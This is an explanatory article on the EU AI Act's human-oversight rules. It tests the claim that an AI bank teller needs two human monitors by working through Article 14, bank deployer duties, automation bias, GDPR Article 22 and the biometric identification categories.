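# Human oversight under the EU AI Act and the claim that an AI bank teller needs two human monitors

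## The claim that an AI bank teller needs two human monitors

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It grades AI systems by the harm they could do and requires human oversight of the riskier ones. People must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop these systems while they are in use. For one kind of biometric system, at least two people must also confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Pieter Garicano based the opening line of his essay *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act* on this two-person rule: "An AI bank teller needs two humans to monitor it." An AI bank teller here means an AI system that serves bank customers in place of a human clerk, whether at a counter, at a kiosk, on the phone or in an app. The essay appeared on 30 October 2024 in Silicon Continent, a newsletter about growth and innovation in Europe, and in it Garicano urged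 the EU to repeal the Act and start again.

### What Garicano wrote

Garicano states no conditions in the opening line, but later writes that installing an AI bank teller is a high-risk case "if it uses real-time biometric info". (Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face image or a fingerprint.) Garicano then quotes the law, under which the bank may not act on the system's identification of a person unless this "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", meaning human beings. Garicano reads this as requiring supervision "not by one but by two humans".

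So Garicano argues for a much narrower claim than the one in the first sentence. Someone who reads only that sentence will picture two employees monitoring every chatbot in a bank's app. Garicano does not argue for that, and the quoted passage would not support it.

Garicano's footnotes cite an article of the Act for the other high-risk duties, but the footnote for the two-monitor requirement gives only a page number, 21. That page is among the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law before its articles begin. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves. Garicano's quotation comes from *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act and starts in the middle of a sentence. The omitted first half limits the rule to "certain biometric identification systems" and gives the reason for it, "the significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect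 match". Garicano also leaves out what follows, where the lawmakers add that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that one of the two people may be the person operating the system.

Paragraph 5 of the EU AI Act's *Article 14* does contain a binding version of the duty, in nearly the same words. But it applies to only one entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, voice or other biometric data with a database. Garicano's phrase "real-time biometric info" is much looser, and the essay contains no argument that an AI bank teller would identify anyone in this way. Under both texts, two people must confirm an identification before the bank acts on it, but they don't have to monitor the teller as it works.

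### The Act in outline

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in 2021. The final version appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024 and entered into force that August. The EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the Act, as under the EU's safety rules for machinery or toys, suppliers must show that a risky product meets certain requirements before they sell it.

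The strictness of those requirements depends on the level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official overview of the law, distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, whose use can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The third covers limited-risk systems, for which the main requirement is transparency, and the fourth covers the many remaining systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness or identifying people remotely by their biometrics. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already falls under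 EU safety law listed in Annex I.

Annex III does not list bank tellers, so the rules for an AI teller depend on what it does. If it answers questions and orders replacement cards, it is treated as a chatbot, and the bank must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. If it assesses loan applicants, it is high-risk because Annex III lists credit scoring, and it needs ordinary human oversight. The two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification.

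Garicano's summary of the bans is too broad. It lists "real time biometric identification in public" as a prohibited practice, which, read literally, would make a face-recognising teller in an open branch illegal however many people checked it. The Act bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces when it is used for law enforcement, so the ban does not cover a bank serving its customers.

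The Act divides responsibility between two main roles. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the bank. A bank that commissions a teller and runs it under its own brand can be both. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

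The provider of a high-risk system must do most of the work. Garicano counts fourteen things a start-up must do before it can release an AI tutor. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, make the system log events automatically, secure it against attack, and build it so that people can interpret its output and stop it. It must also run a quality management system, pass a conformity assessment (a formal check that all of this is in place) and register the system in an EU database. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

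The list is broadly right but overstates the start-up's burden. Only certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and only providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, but biometric systems may need an outside body to assess them. A teller that identified people remotely would therefore face the heaviest version of the regime, even without counting the second human checker.

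### When the duties apply

Garicano expected the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026, which was the date in the Act at the time. But the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, postponed them. It moved the duties for the uses in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, and because keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good cause.

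The standards were indeed well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by Parliament's research service, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in preparation. The timeline's latest version, dated 21 October 2026, gives the same two starting dates for high-risk systems.

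Critics had wanted more than a delay. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for the EU to suspend the high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* took up his call and repeated the case against the Act, using the AI tutor as its example instead of the bank teller. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although the duty to tell customers about chatbots still took effect in August 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

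Raposo's verdict on the two-person rule is hard to dispute. The amending regulation did not change Article 14 or Annex III, so Garicano's 2024 reading of them is as right or wrong as it was then. But the claim is in the present tense, and no bank will need two people under this rule until 2 December 2027.

Some AI tellers may not need two monitors even then. The high-risk duties apply to a system that was already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 regulation makes clear that this grace period covers the whole model line, so a supplier can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A bank could install a biometric teller in 2027, keep its design unchanged and stay outside the two-person rule for years. It is doubtful that many banks would manage this, because suppliers of AI products rarely go long without changing them.

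### AI tellers in use

Banks already use AI tellers, though only for fairly simple tasks. In November 2024, the South Korean bank Shinhan opened an unstaffed "AI Branch" in Seoul. An AI banker at the entrance directs customers to counters where other AI bankers open accounts, issue bank cards and exchange currency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shinhan Bank Opens First 'AI Branch' in Seosomun*. The AI bankers run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so customers can talk to them in ordinary sentences.

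In May 2025 Shinhan added an AI counter inside a normal branch elsewhere in the city. Asia Business Daily's *Shinhan Bank Expands AI Presence with New AI Counter and ChatGPT Integration* quotes a bank official as saying that the AI bankers improve by dealing with many customers, and that the first site had too few. The bank planned to connect the counter to ChatGPT within a month and to add advice on housing loans by the end of the year. An AI teller upgraded at that pace in the EU could quickly lose its grace period if regulators counted the upgrades as significant design changes.

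The EU's examples of AI bank tellers are mostly in phone apps. In April 2025, Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, announced Ava, an avatar in its banking app that answers questions in natural language (Commerzbank, 2025). FStech's *Commerzbank launches in-app AI assistant* reports that Ava can order a credit card, block or unblock one and change limits, and that it passes harder cases to staff in the customer centre. Ava was still handling simple requests in February 2026, when Christiane Vorspel, the bank's chief operating officer, told the consultancy Horváth that it deals with over 30,000 inquiries a month and settles more than 70% of them without human help (Sleegers, 2026, *Christiane Vorspel conducts Commerzbank's agile AI orchestra*).

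On those figures, if Garicano's claim applied unconditionally and two people had to confirm every inquiry separately, Ava would generate at least 60,000 human checks a month. Commerzbank would do better to switch it off and have one employee answer each customer. But customers log into an app before they reach Ava, so the bank already knows who they are and Ava doesn't have to identify anyone. Garicano's example requires a different system, perhaps a branch camera that picks out a customer's face from everyone in the room and calls up the account before the customer speaks.

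### Three questions in one sentence

Garicano's sentence combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the law requires two people to check an AI bank teller. The answer depends on what the Act means by human oversight, which biometric systems fall under the stricter rule, and what the two people then have to do. The second is whether two people would catch more of the machine's errors than one. The Act can't settle that, because it depends on how people behave when they check a computer's work and whether a second checker is as careful as the first. The third is whether the extra protection is worth its cost. Garicano treats a second human as self-evidently absurd, but the lawmakers wanted to prevent a particular harm, the misidentification of a person, and preventing it could require anything from a few seconds of a clerk's time to a second salary.

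## What the EU AI Act means by human oversight

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 of the EU AI Act set out the general rules for human oversight, which apply to every high-risk AI system. Paragraph 5 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification.

### Design, aim and measures

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This expressly includes "human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens, alerts and controls an overseer uses to interact with the system. The duty therefore begins during design, well before a bank buys the system. If no overseer could follow what the system was doing, the provider would be in breach even if the bank assigned ten people to oversee it.

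Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and, in particular, risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. They do not include the bank's own losses, so an employee who watches an AI teller only to see how many borrowers default is sensibly protecting the bank but not serving the purpose of Article 14.

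Oversight had this supporting role from the start. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces it to an expert group that advised the Commission before it drafted the law. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and thought that intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article by Polish lawyers published by In Principle, explains the reasoning behind the group's work, which is that even where AI outperforms people, only people understand the broader context in which it operates. People in general may understand that context, but an employee with forty files to clear in a morning may not have time to think about it.

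Paragraph 3 describes two kinds of practical measures, and the provider can rely on either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out. For an AI bank teller, the provider might build in an automatic handover to staff when a customer's payslips contradict the income they declared. The bank, as deployer, would then have staff available to take the case.

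The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a very similar example about welfare claims. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that automated systems are often bad at recognising cases they can't handle. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may continue unless its designers gave it a way to pass the case to a person.

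### A teller that decides on small loans

Suppose a bank's app includes an AI teller that handles loan applications of up to €3,000. The teller reads a customer's account history, estimates how likely the customer is to repay, and approves or refuses the loan. It is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness. But the customer has already logged in, so the teller doesn't identify anyone remotely and the two-person rule does not apply.

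Having an employee approve each loan would not take the bank's system out of the high-risk category. In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the Commission took the position that putting a person in the process does not change how the Act classifies a system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the system's overseers to do. The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor its operation, so that they notice when something goes wrong. The provider of the loan teller might have to tell the bank that it trained the model mostly on people with monthly salaries, and that its estimates for freelancers are less reliable. The overseer would also need a screen that shows approvals and refusals over time. If refusals doubled one day because a large employer had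 changed the format of its payroll data, no single application would look odd, so only someone watching the totals would notice.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This matters most when the system makes recommendations and a person decides. At the bank, an overseer who opens a refused application and sees a red "refuse" at the top knows the AI teller's verdict before reading the file. The provider could show the customer's details first and the verdict last, or require the overseer to write down a reason before agreeing.

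The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the teller shows a score of 0.12, the overseer has to know whether that is the probability of a missed payment, what period it covers, and which facts raised or lowered it. Without that information, the overseer can't tell whether a bad score reflects the customer's finances or an error in the calculation.

Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the bank's employee might send a recently widowed customer, whose only credit history is a joint account, straight to a human adviser. The employee might also grant a loan that the AI teller would refuse, or undo a refusal from the day before. The employee has little practical power to do this if departing from the teller's decision requires a manager's signature while accepting it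 takes one click.

Finally, the overseer must be able to use a stop button or something similar to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The meaning of that is fairly clear for a lift or a surgical robot. For a loan teller, it presumably means that pending applications go to staff instead of being automatically refused, and that no customer is left with a signed contract and no money. The provider's stop button therefore works only if the bank keeps some loan officers to take over the applications.

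### The bank's own duties

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, in this case the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists other duties under the article, including using relevant and sufficiently representative input data and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

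Authority is probably the easiest quality on that list to neglect. The EDPS cites Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A bank's loan overseer without such power would not satisfy Article 26, however well trained.

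A bank that breaches Article 26 risks the same maximum fine as a provider that breaches Article 14. For any large bank, that maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover.

It is less clear whether the provider or the bank should answer for automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of it, but the bias occurs among the bank's staff. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier point out that its known causes include tiredness, workload and the social environment, none of which the provider controls. They argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the bank must deal with the causes it controls. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and they present this only as a plausible interpretation. The alternative is worse, because a bank could then give one employee four hundred files a day and leave the provider to answer for the result.

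### No fixed number of overseers

Paragraphs 1 to 4 do not set a number of overseers. Paragraph 5 requires "at least two natural persons" for remote biometric identification and introduces this requirement with the words "in addition", which would be pointless if the plural "natural persons" in the earlier paragraphs already meant at least two. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of "at least one human operator", although it adds that its paper is not a legal interpretation.

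The number of people needed to oversee the loan teller therefore depends on how many applications it handles. One employee with other duties might be enough for forty applications a day, but for four thousand the bank would need a team or a system that selects the cases most worth a person's time.

The bank will probably have to train more than one person, because the AI teller also runs overnight, when its usual overseer is off duty. Someone must still be able to stop it then, whether on a night shift or on call. However many people take turns, only one oversees the teller at a time. This differs from the two-person rule because nobody has to confirm what a colleague has already checked.

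### Approving, watching and reviewing

Human oversight can take several forms. In a 2020 policy paper, which Griesel and Matschak summarise, the Commission gave four examples. In the first, the system's output has no effect until a person has reviewed it. In the second, the output takes effect at once, but a person can review and revise it later. In the third, a person monitors the system in operation and can intervene or switch it off. In the fourth, the designers build in limits and the system hands over to a person when it reaches them, so no one needs to be on duty in ordinary cases.

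Article 14 does not make any of these compulsory. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, draws similar distinctions in a guide to the article (AESIA, 2025). It uses "human participation" for the ability to intervene in every decision, "human control" for intervening during the system's life and monitoring its operation, and "human command" for overseeing the system's activity as a whole and deciding when to use it. AESIA considers human participation impossible or undesirable in many cases. Most banks would agree, because an AI teller that waits for an employee before every answer saves very little work.

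Paragraph 1 does not require continuous watching either. It requires that people can oversee the system during the period in which it is in use. Reviewing Monday's refusals on Tuesday can be part of that oversight, because the teller is still in service then. But it can't be all of it, because an overseer who only sees last week's files cannot stop the system when it starts to go wrong.

The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because the operator can step in before the output takes effect. For the loan teller, how much this matters depends on the decision. If the teller wrongly refuses €1,500 for a boiler, reversing the refusal the next day repairs most of the damage. If it lends to someone who can't afford the repayments, the money may be gone by the time anyone reviews the loan. The bank could reasonably hold the riskier approvals for an employee to review and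 check a sample of refusals afterwards, and neither task would need two people.

### The customer's right to a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives the loan teller's customers the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has consented. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

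An overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act oversees the whole system and can act without waiting for a complaint. The person who intervenes under the GDPR handles the case of a single customer who has asked for intervention. The same employee could do both jobs, but a bank's arrangements for one don't cover the other.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made it much less safe to respond to Article 22 by having an employee sign off every decision so that none is solely automated. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks looked at its scores and then decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the automated step was decisive for the final decision,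 even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

In 2021, before that ruling, the EU's data protection authorities had suggested that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it does not guarantee this. A bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26, train its overseers well, warn them about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They seem to be right, because the Court's test depends on what actually determined the outcome, and Article 14 only covers what an overseer is able to do.

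From 2017, for example, Durham police in England used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. In such cases, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating on its own and set up the oversight accordingly.

The GDPR and the AI Act do not cover all the same systems. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that SCHUFA's scoring counts as AI under the Act. A bank that uses an old-fashioned scoring formula could therefore be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR but not Article 14 of the AI Act. The loan teller uses AI and personal data, so it will usually be subject to both.

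### Whether the oversight has to work

Article 14 does not make clear whether oversight must succeed or only be possible. Most of the wording suggests it need only be possible. The system must be one that people "can" effectively oversee, the provider must ensure that overseers are "enabled" to do certain things, and oversight "shall aim" to reduce risk. A provider could argue that it has complied once it has supplied a clear manual and a working stop button, even if the bank's overseers then approve every refusal without checking it.

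Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument, at least for automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice requirement and just put a warning in the instructions. In their view, the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 makes effectiveness the legal standard, which is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the warning had any effect. If overseers still trusted the system too much, that could be evidence that the provider or the bank had failed in its duty.

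They admit that such a failure would be difficult to prove. One wrongly confirmed refusal could be an ordinary slip, so it takes many decisions to establish a bias. Repeating the bank's whole oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check time stamps for signs that overseers were not paying attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) makes the related point that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight.

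In many cases nobody knows what the right answer was. When the teller refuses a loan, the customer never gets the chance to repay it, so the bank never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Fairness is even harder to judge. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a company uses AI to choose candidates for job interviews. The provider states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The system picks three out of ten women and four out of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and falls below the threshold. The company's overseer may still consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage, so the provider's threshold does not settle whether the overseer is right.

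Article 14 probably requires oversight in which ordinary employees, with the training and time they really get, would catch a good share of the serious errors. It can't require them to catch every error, because paragraph 2 covers minimising risks as well as preventing them. But "effectively" has to add something to "overseen", and the reading above is the most natural way to give it meaning. On that reading, a provider needs some evidence of how people perform with its system, not just a sentence in the manual. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That is stricter than the text of the Act, but it is a good definition for a bank that wants to know whether its money is well spent.

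Paragraph 3 also makes the standard more flexible by requiring measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". These factors can conflict, as they do for the loan teller. The sums are small, which suggests lighter oversight, but the teller decides alone, which suggests heavier oversight, as would having many customers with no other source of credit. The Act contains no method for weighing these factors against each other.

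The five abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might therefore not have to supply a stop button for a model that scores loan applications in monthly batches, because the bank can choose not to run the next batch. The small size of the loans seems a much weaker reason to leave out the power to override refusals. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft law, note that these rules allow limited flexibility because they apply only to systems that lawmakers have already classified as high-risk.

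"Proportionate" also means something different in each of the two legal traditions that the Act combines. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that product safety law assumes measurable harm and an acceptable level of risk, while fundamental rights law weighs interests to give each person the greatest possible protection. A teller that wrongly refused 2% of applicants might be acceptable under product safety law, but few lawyers would call it acceptable under fundamental rights law if most of the people wrongly refused had foreign surnames.

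### Why automation bias and no other bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they searched the Act's history for the reason. The phrase was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, but the recitals of the final law contain no such explanation. They found nothing that explains why the Act names this bias and not others.

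The choice matters because people also make the opposite mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust a machine less than a person even when the machine is more accurate. An overseer with this bias might overrule the loan teller's sound refusals and approve loans that customers can't repay. A provider anxious to comply with Article 14 might make this worse by filling the screen with doubts about its own product. The extra errors would harm both the bank and its customers.

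Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's focus may reflect a decision by lawmakers to tolerate human mistakes as long as these do not hand decision-making power to machines. That choice would favour human autonomy, even if it made decisions somewhat less accurate. The position is coherent, but nothing in the Act states it, and it fits awkwardly with an article whose declared aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A customer who falls into debt because an overseer distrusted a correct warning suffers the same harm as one who falls into debt because of a machine error.

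They would prefer the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers too, have to consider every relevant bias. They also point to a gap in the Act, which exempts some listed systems that only support a human decision and lets providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. If people over-rely on such a system, its support may in effect be the decision. The exemption doesn't cover the loan teller, because the Act treats every listed system that profiles people as high-risk, and a credit assessment is a form of profiling.

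### The state of official guidance

A bank preparing an AI loan teller for December 2027, when the duties begin, would find only partial guidance. AESIA's December 2025 guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and proposes practical measures. Its two running examples are an insulin pump and a system that automatically grants public aid, which is fairly similar to granting a small loan. As a rule of thumb, AESIA suggests that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and governance it needs. The guide is not binding, and AESIA intends it only as a stopgap until the European standards are ready.

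The standards matter more, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. AESIA's guide refers to a single draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the standards bodies have since split up these topics. The May 2026 draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers only logging, and human oversight now has its own draft, Part 3 (prEN 18229-3).

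The German standards body DIN published that draft on 7 August 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. This supports the view that oversight need not mean approving every decision. The draft also has clauses on how quickly overseers must react, on overload, and on what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final version, a provider that follows the standard will find it hard to rely only on a warning in the manual, which is the outcome Laux and Ruschemeier want.

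Germany's public enquiry on the draft ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Two weeks later, the European Parliament's timeline still listed the oversight standard as in preparation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that could speed up the next stage by letting the two bodies skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. They would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, so the first version might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

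The Commission has promised guidance on the Act. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of guidelines planned for 2026, including one set on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers. These two sets could explain "effective" and "commensurate", but no draft of either appears to be public as of early December 2026. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, not how to comply, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Commission guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

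In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks across the EU, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. According to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025), the comparison concentrated on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, so it applies directly to the loan teller. The EBA found no significant contradictions, but Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* notes that a bank that complies with one set of rules does not automatically comply with the other. The Act lets banks meet some requirements through what they already do under financial law. It does not allow this for human oversight, even though banks already have extensive controls. The law firm attributes the difference to the purpose of the rules, since banking supervision protects financial stability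 and the AI Act protects fundamental rights. A bank could reuse the committee that already reviews its credit models, but the committee would have to start looking at what happens to the people the bank turns away.

Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said in an interview that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at several points in the process as well as at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that even in highly automated tasks such as fraud detection, banks need to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". In the remarks quoted in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), neither official said how many people that would take.

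## Which systems need a two-person check

Annex III of the AI Act lists three kinds of high-risk biometric system. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, point 1(b) covers systems that infer sensitive traits such as ethnic origin from people's bodies or behaviour, and point 1(c) covers emotion recognition. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) refers only to point 1(a).

The EU AI Act also lets EU or national law exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the rule where it would be disproportionate. Banks have no such exemption, so their need for a two-person check depends on whether the AI teller carries out remote biometric identification.

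### Identification and verification

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three conditions that a system must all meet to fit the definition of remote biometric identification in *Article 3* of the Act.

The system's purpose must be to establish who someone is from biometric data. Software that follows a man through a building by his blue jacket does not do this, because a jacket is not biometric data. Biometric data includes voice, gait and typing rhythm as well as faces, and the identity need not be the person's legal name.

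The system must also identify people without their active involvement. In the Commission's example of a metro station, a passenger who walks up to a face scanner at the ticket gate is actively involved, while a passenger recognised by a surveillance camera on the ceiling is not. Telling passengers about the camera does not make them actively involved. They have to take part, for instance by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor that the operator has placed for that purpose.

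Finally, the system must compare the person's data with a reference database. The database can hold data on one person or many, and a private company's collection of voice recordings would qualify.

Biometric verification is a one-to-one comparison of a person's biometric data with data the same person provided earlier. A bank uses it to check whether a customer is Ms Novák, as she claims, whereas it would use identification to find out who she is. Point 1(a) excludes verification if its "sole purpose" is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

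Lawmakers treated verification differently because, according to *Recital 17*, it is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote identification may process the data of many people who take no part in it. The recital also excludes from remote identification any check that confirms someone's identity solely to give them access to a service, a device or a building. *Recital 54* adds that inaccurate remote identification can produce biased results, particularly with regard to age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. The two concerns don't always occur together, because a system that isn't remote can also make many mistakes.

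The Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, applies the exclusion to banks. Its examples of systems outside point 1(a) include those that make it easier to log in to a bank account online or to call a bank's customer service about specific transactions. An AI bank teller in an app or on a phone line would normally use biometrics for these purposes.

### Seven AI bank tellers

The table shows how the Act and the draft guidelines apply to seven AI bank tellers. All seven must also make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.

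| AI bank teller | Status under the Act | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that asks for a PIN | Not high-risk | No |
| Compares a customer's face with that customer's own record | Biometric verification, not high-risk | No |
| Searches all enrolled customers for the face of someone who steps up to it | Identification, but not remote under the draft | No |
| Also compares that face with a list of fraudsters | Unclear | Unclear |
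| Uses a ceiling camera to recognise people as they enter | Remote biometric identification, high-risk | Yes |
| Assesses credit | High-risk | No |
| Infers emotions from the voice | High-risk | No |

The chatbot that asks for a PIN uses no biometric data, so the only duty that applies is to disclose that it is AI. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidance on that duty on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect.

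The bank could move this chatbot into the strictest category by recording how customers type and comparing their rhythm with samples from known fraudsters. The Commission gives a very similar example of identification that can be remote, in which a system finds whoever typed a fraudulent message by matching their typing rhythm with stored samples. The bank would probably need two people to confirm a match, even though the customer would still see only a chatbot and a PIN.

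An AI teller that compares a customer's face with the customer's own record carries out verification. It is not high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply and the Act does not require even one overseer. In the draft, the Commission describes verification as a comparison with data on the customer's own phone or card, or in an encrypted database to which only the customer has the key. A bank that stores face records on its own servers and keeps the key does not fit that description, but Article 3 contains no such condition. A customer who looks into a camera to log in is also actively involved, so the system would not be remote.

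### Searching all enrolled customers

Another AI teller identifies customers by face instead of asking who they are. A customer steps up to the counter and looks into the camera, and the teller searches for a match among all enrolled customers. This is not verification as Article 3 defines it, because the comparison is one-to-many. The system is still outside point 1(a) of Annex III if the customer's active involvement means that the identification is not remote.

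The Commission takes that position in several examples. One is a power plant where a camera at the entrance compares each face with those of everyone allowed in. Although the Commission discusses this example alongside verification, it expressly calls the comparison one-to-many and concludes that this is not remote identification. Another example is the "smart corridor", in which cameras recognise registered visitors to a concert or stadium as they walk through without stopping. The Commission considers these visitors active participants because they registered and the system only controls access. A customer who stops at a counter and faces a camera is more obviously participating than they are.

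The chance of a false match, in which the system names the wrong person, grows with the number of records searched. Suppose the teller wrongly accepts one comparison in a million. A stranger who claims to be a particular customer has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the teller searches 100,000 customers, the stranger's chance of matching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The bank could reduce this by setting a stricter threshold or also asking for a card. Still, lawmakers justified the two-person rule by the consequences of an incorrect match, so it is a little odd that the rule doesn't cover a search with this much risk of a false match because of where the customer stood.

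It is harder to tell on the phone whether a customer is actively involved. The Commission doesn't count calls to a bank's customer service as remote identification, but it does count matching voices against a database when the speakers aren't actively involved. An AI teller that asks callers to repeat a phrase so that it can recognise them is probably outside the category, but one that silently searches a database for every caller's voice while they explain their problem may fall within it, even though they chose to ring the bank.

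### The list of fraudsters

An AI teller at the counter might also compare the customer's face with a list of people who have defrauded the bank. Two examples in the Commission's draft are close to this case, but they suggest opposite answers about whether it needs a two-person check.

At an automated border gate, a camera verifies a traveller's identity by comparing their face with the image on their passport's chip. If the gate compares the face with a criminal database, such as Interpol's, at the same time, the Commission counts the system as remote biometric identification. The Commission excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that compares visitors with a blacklist, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in. Like the border gate and the stadium, the bank would be checking the face of someone who deliberately walks up to a camera against a list of unwanted people.

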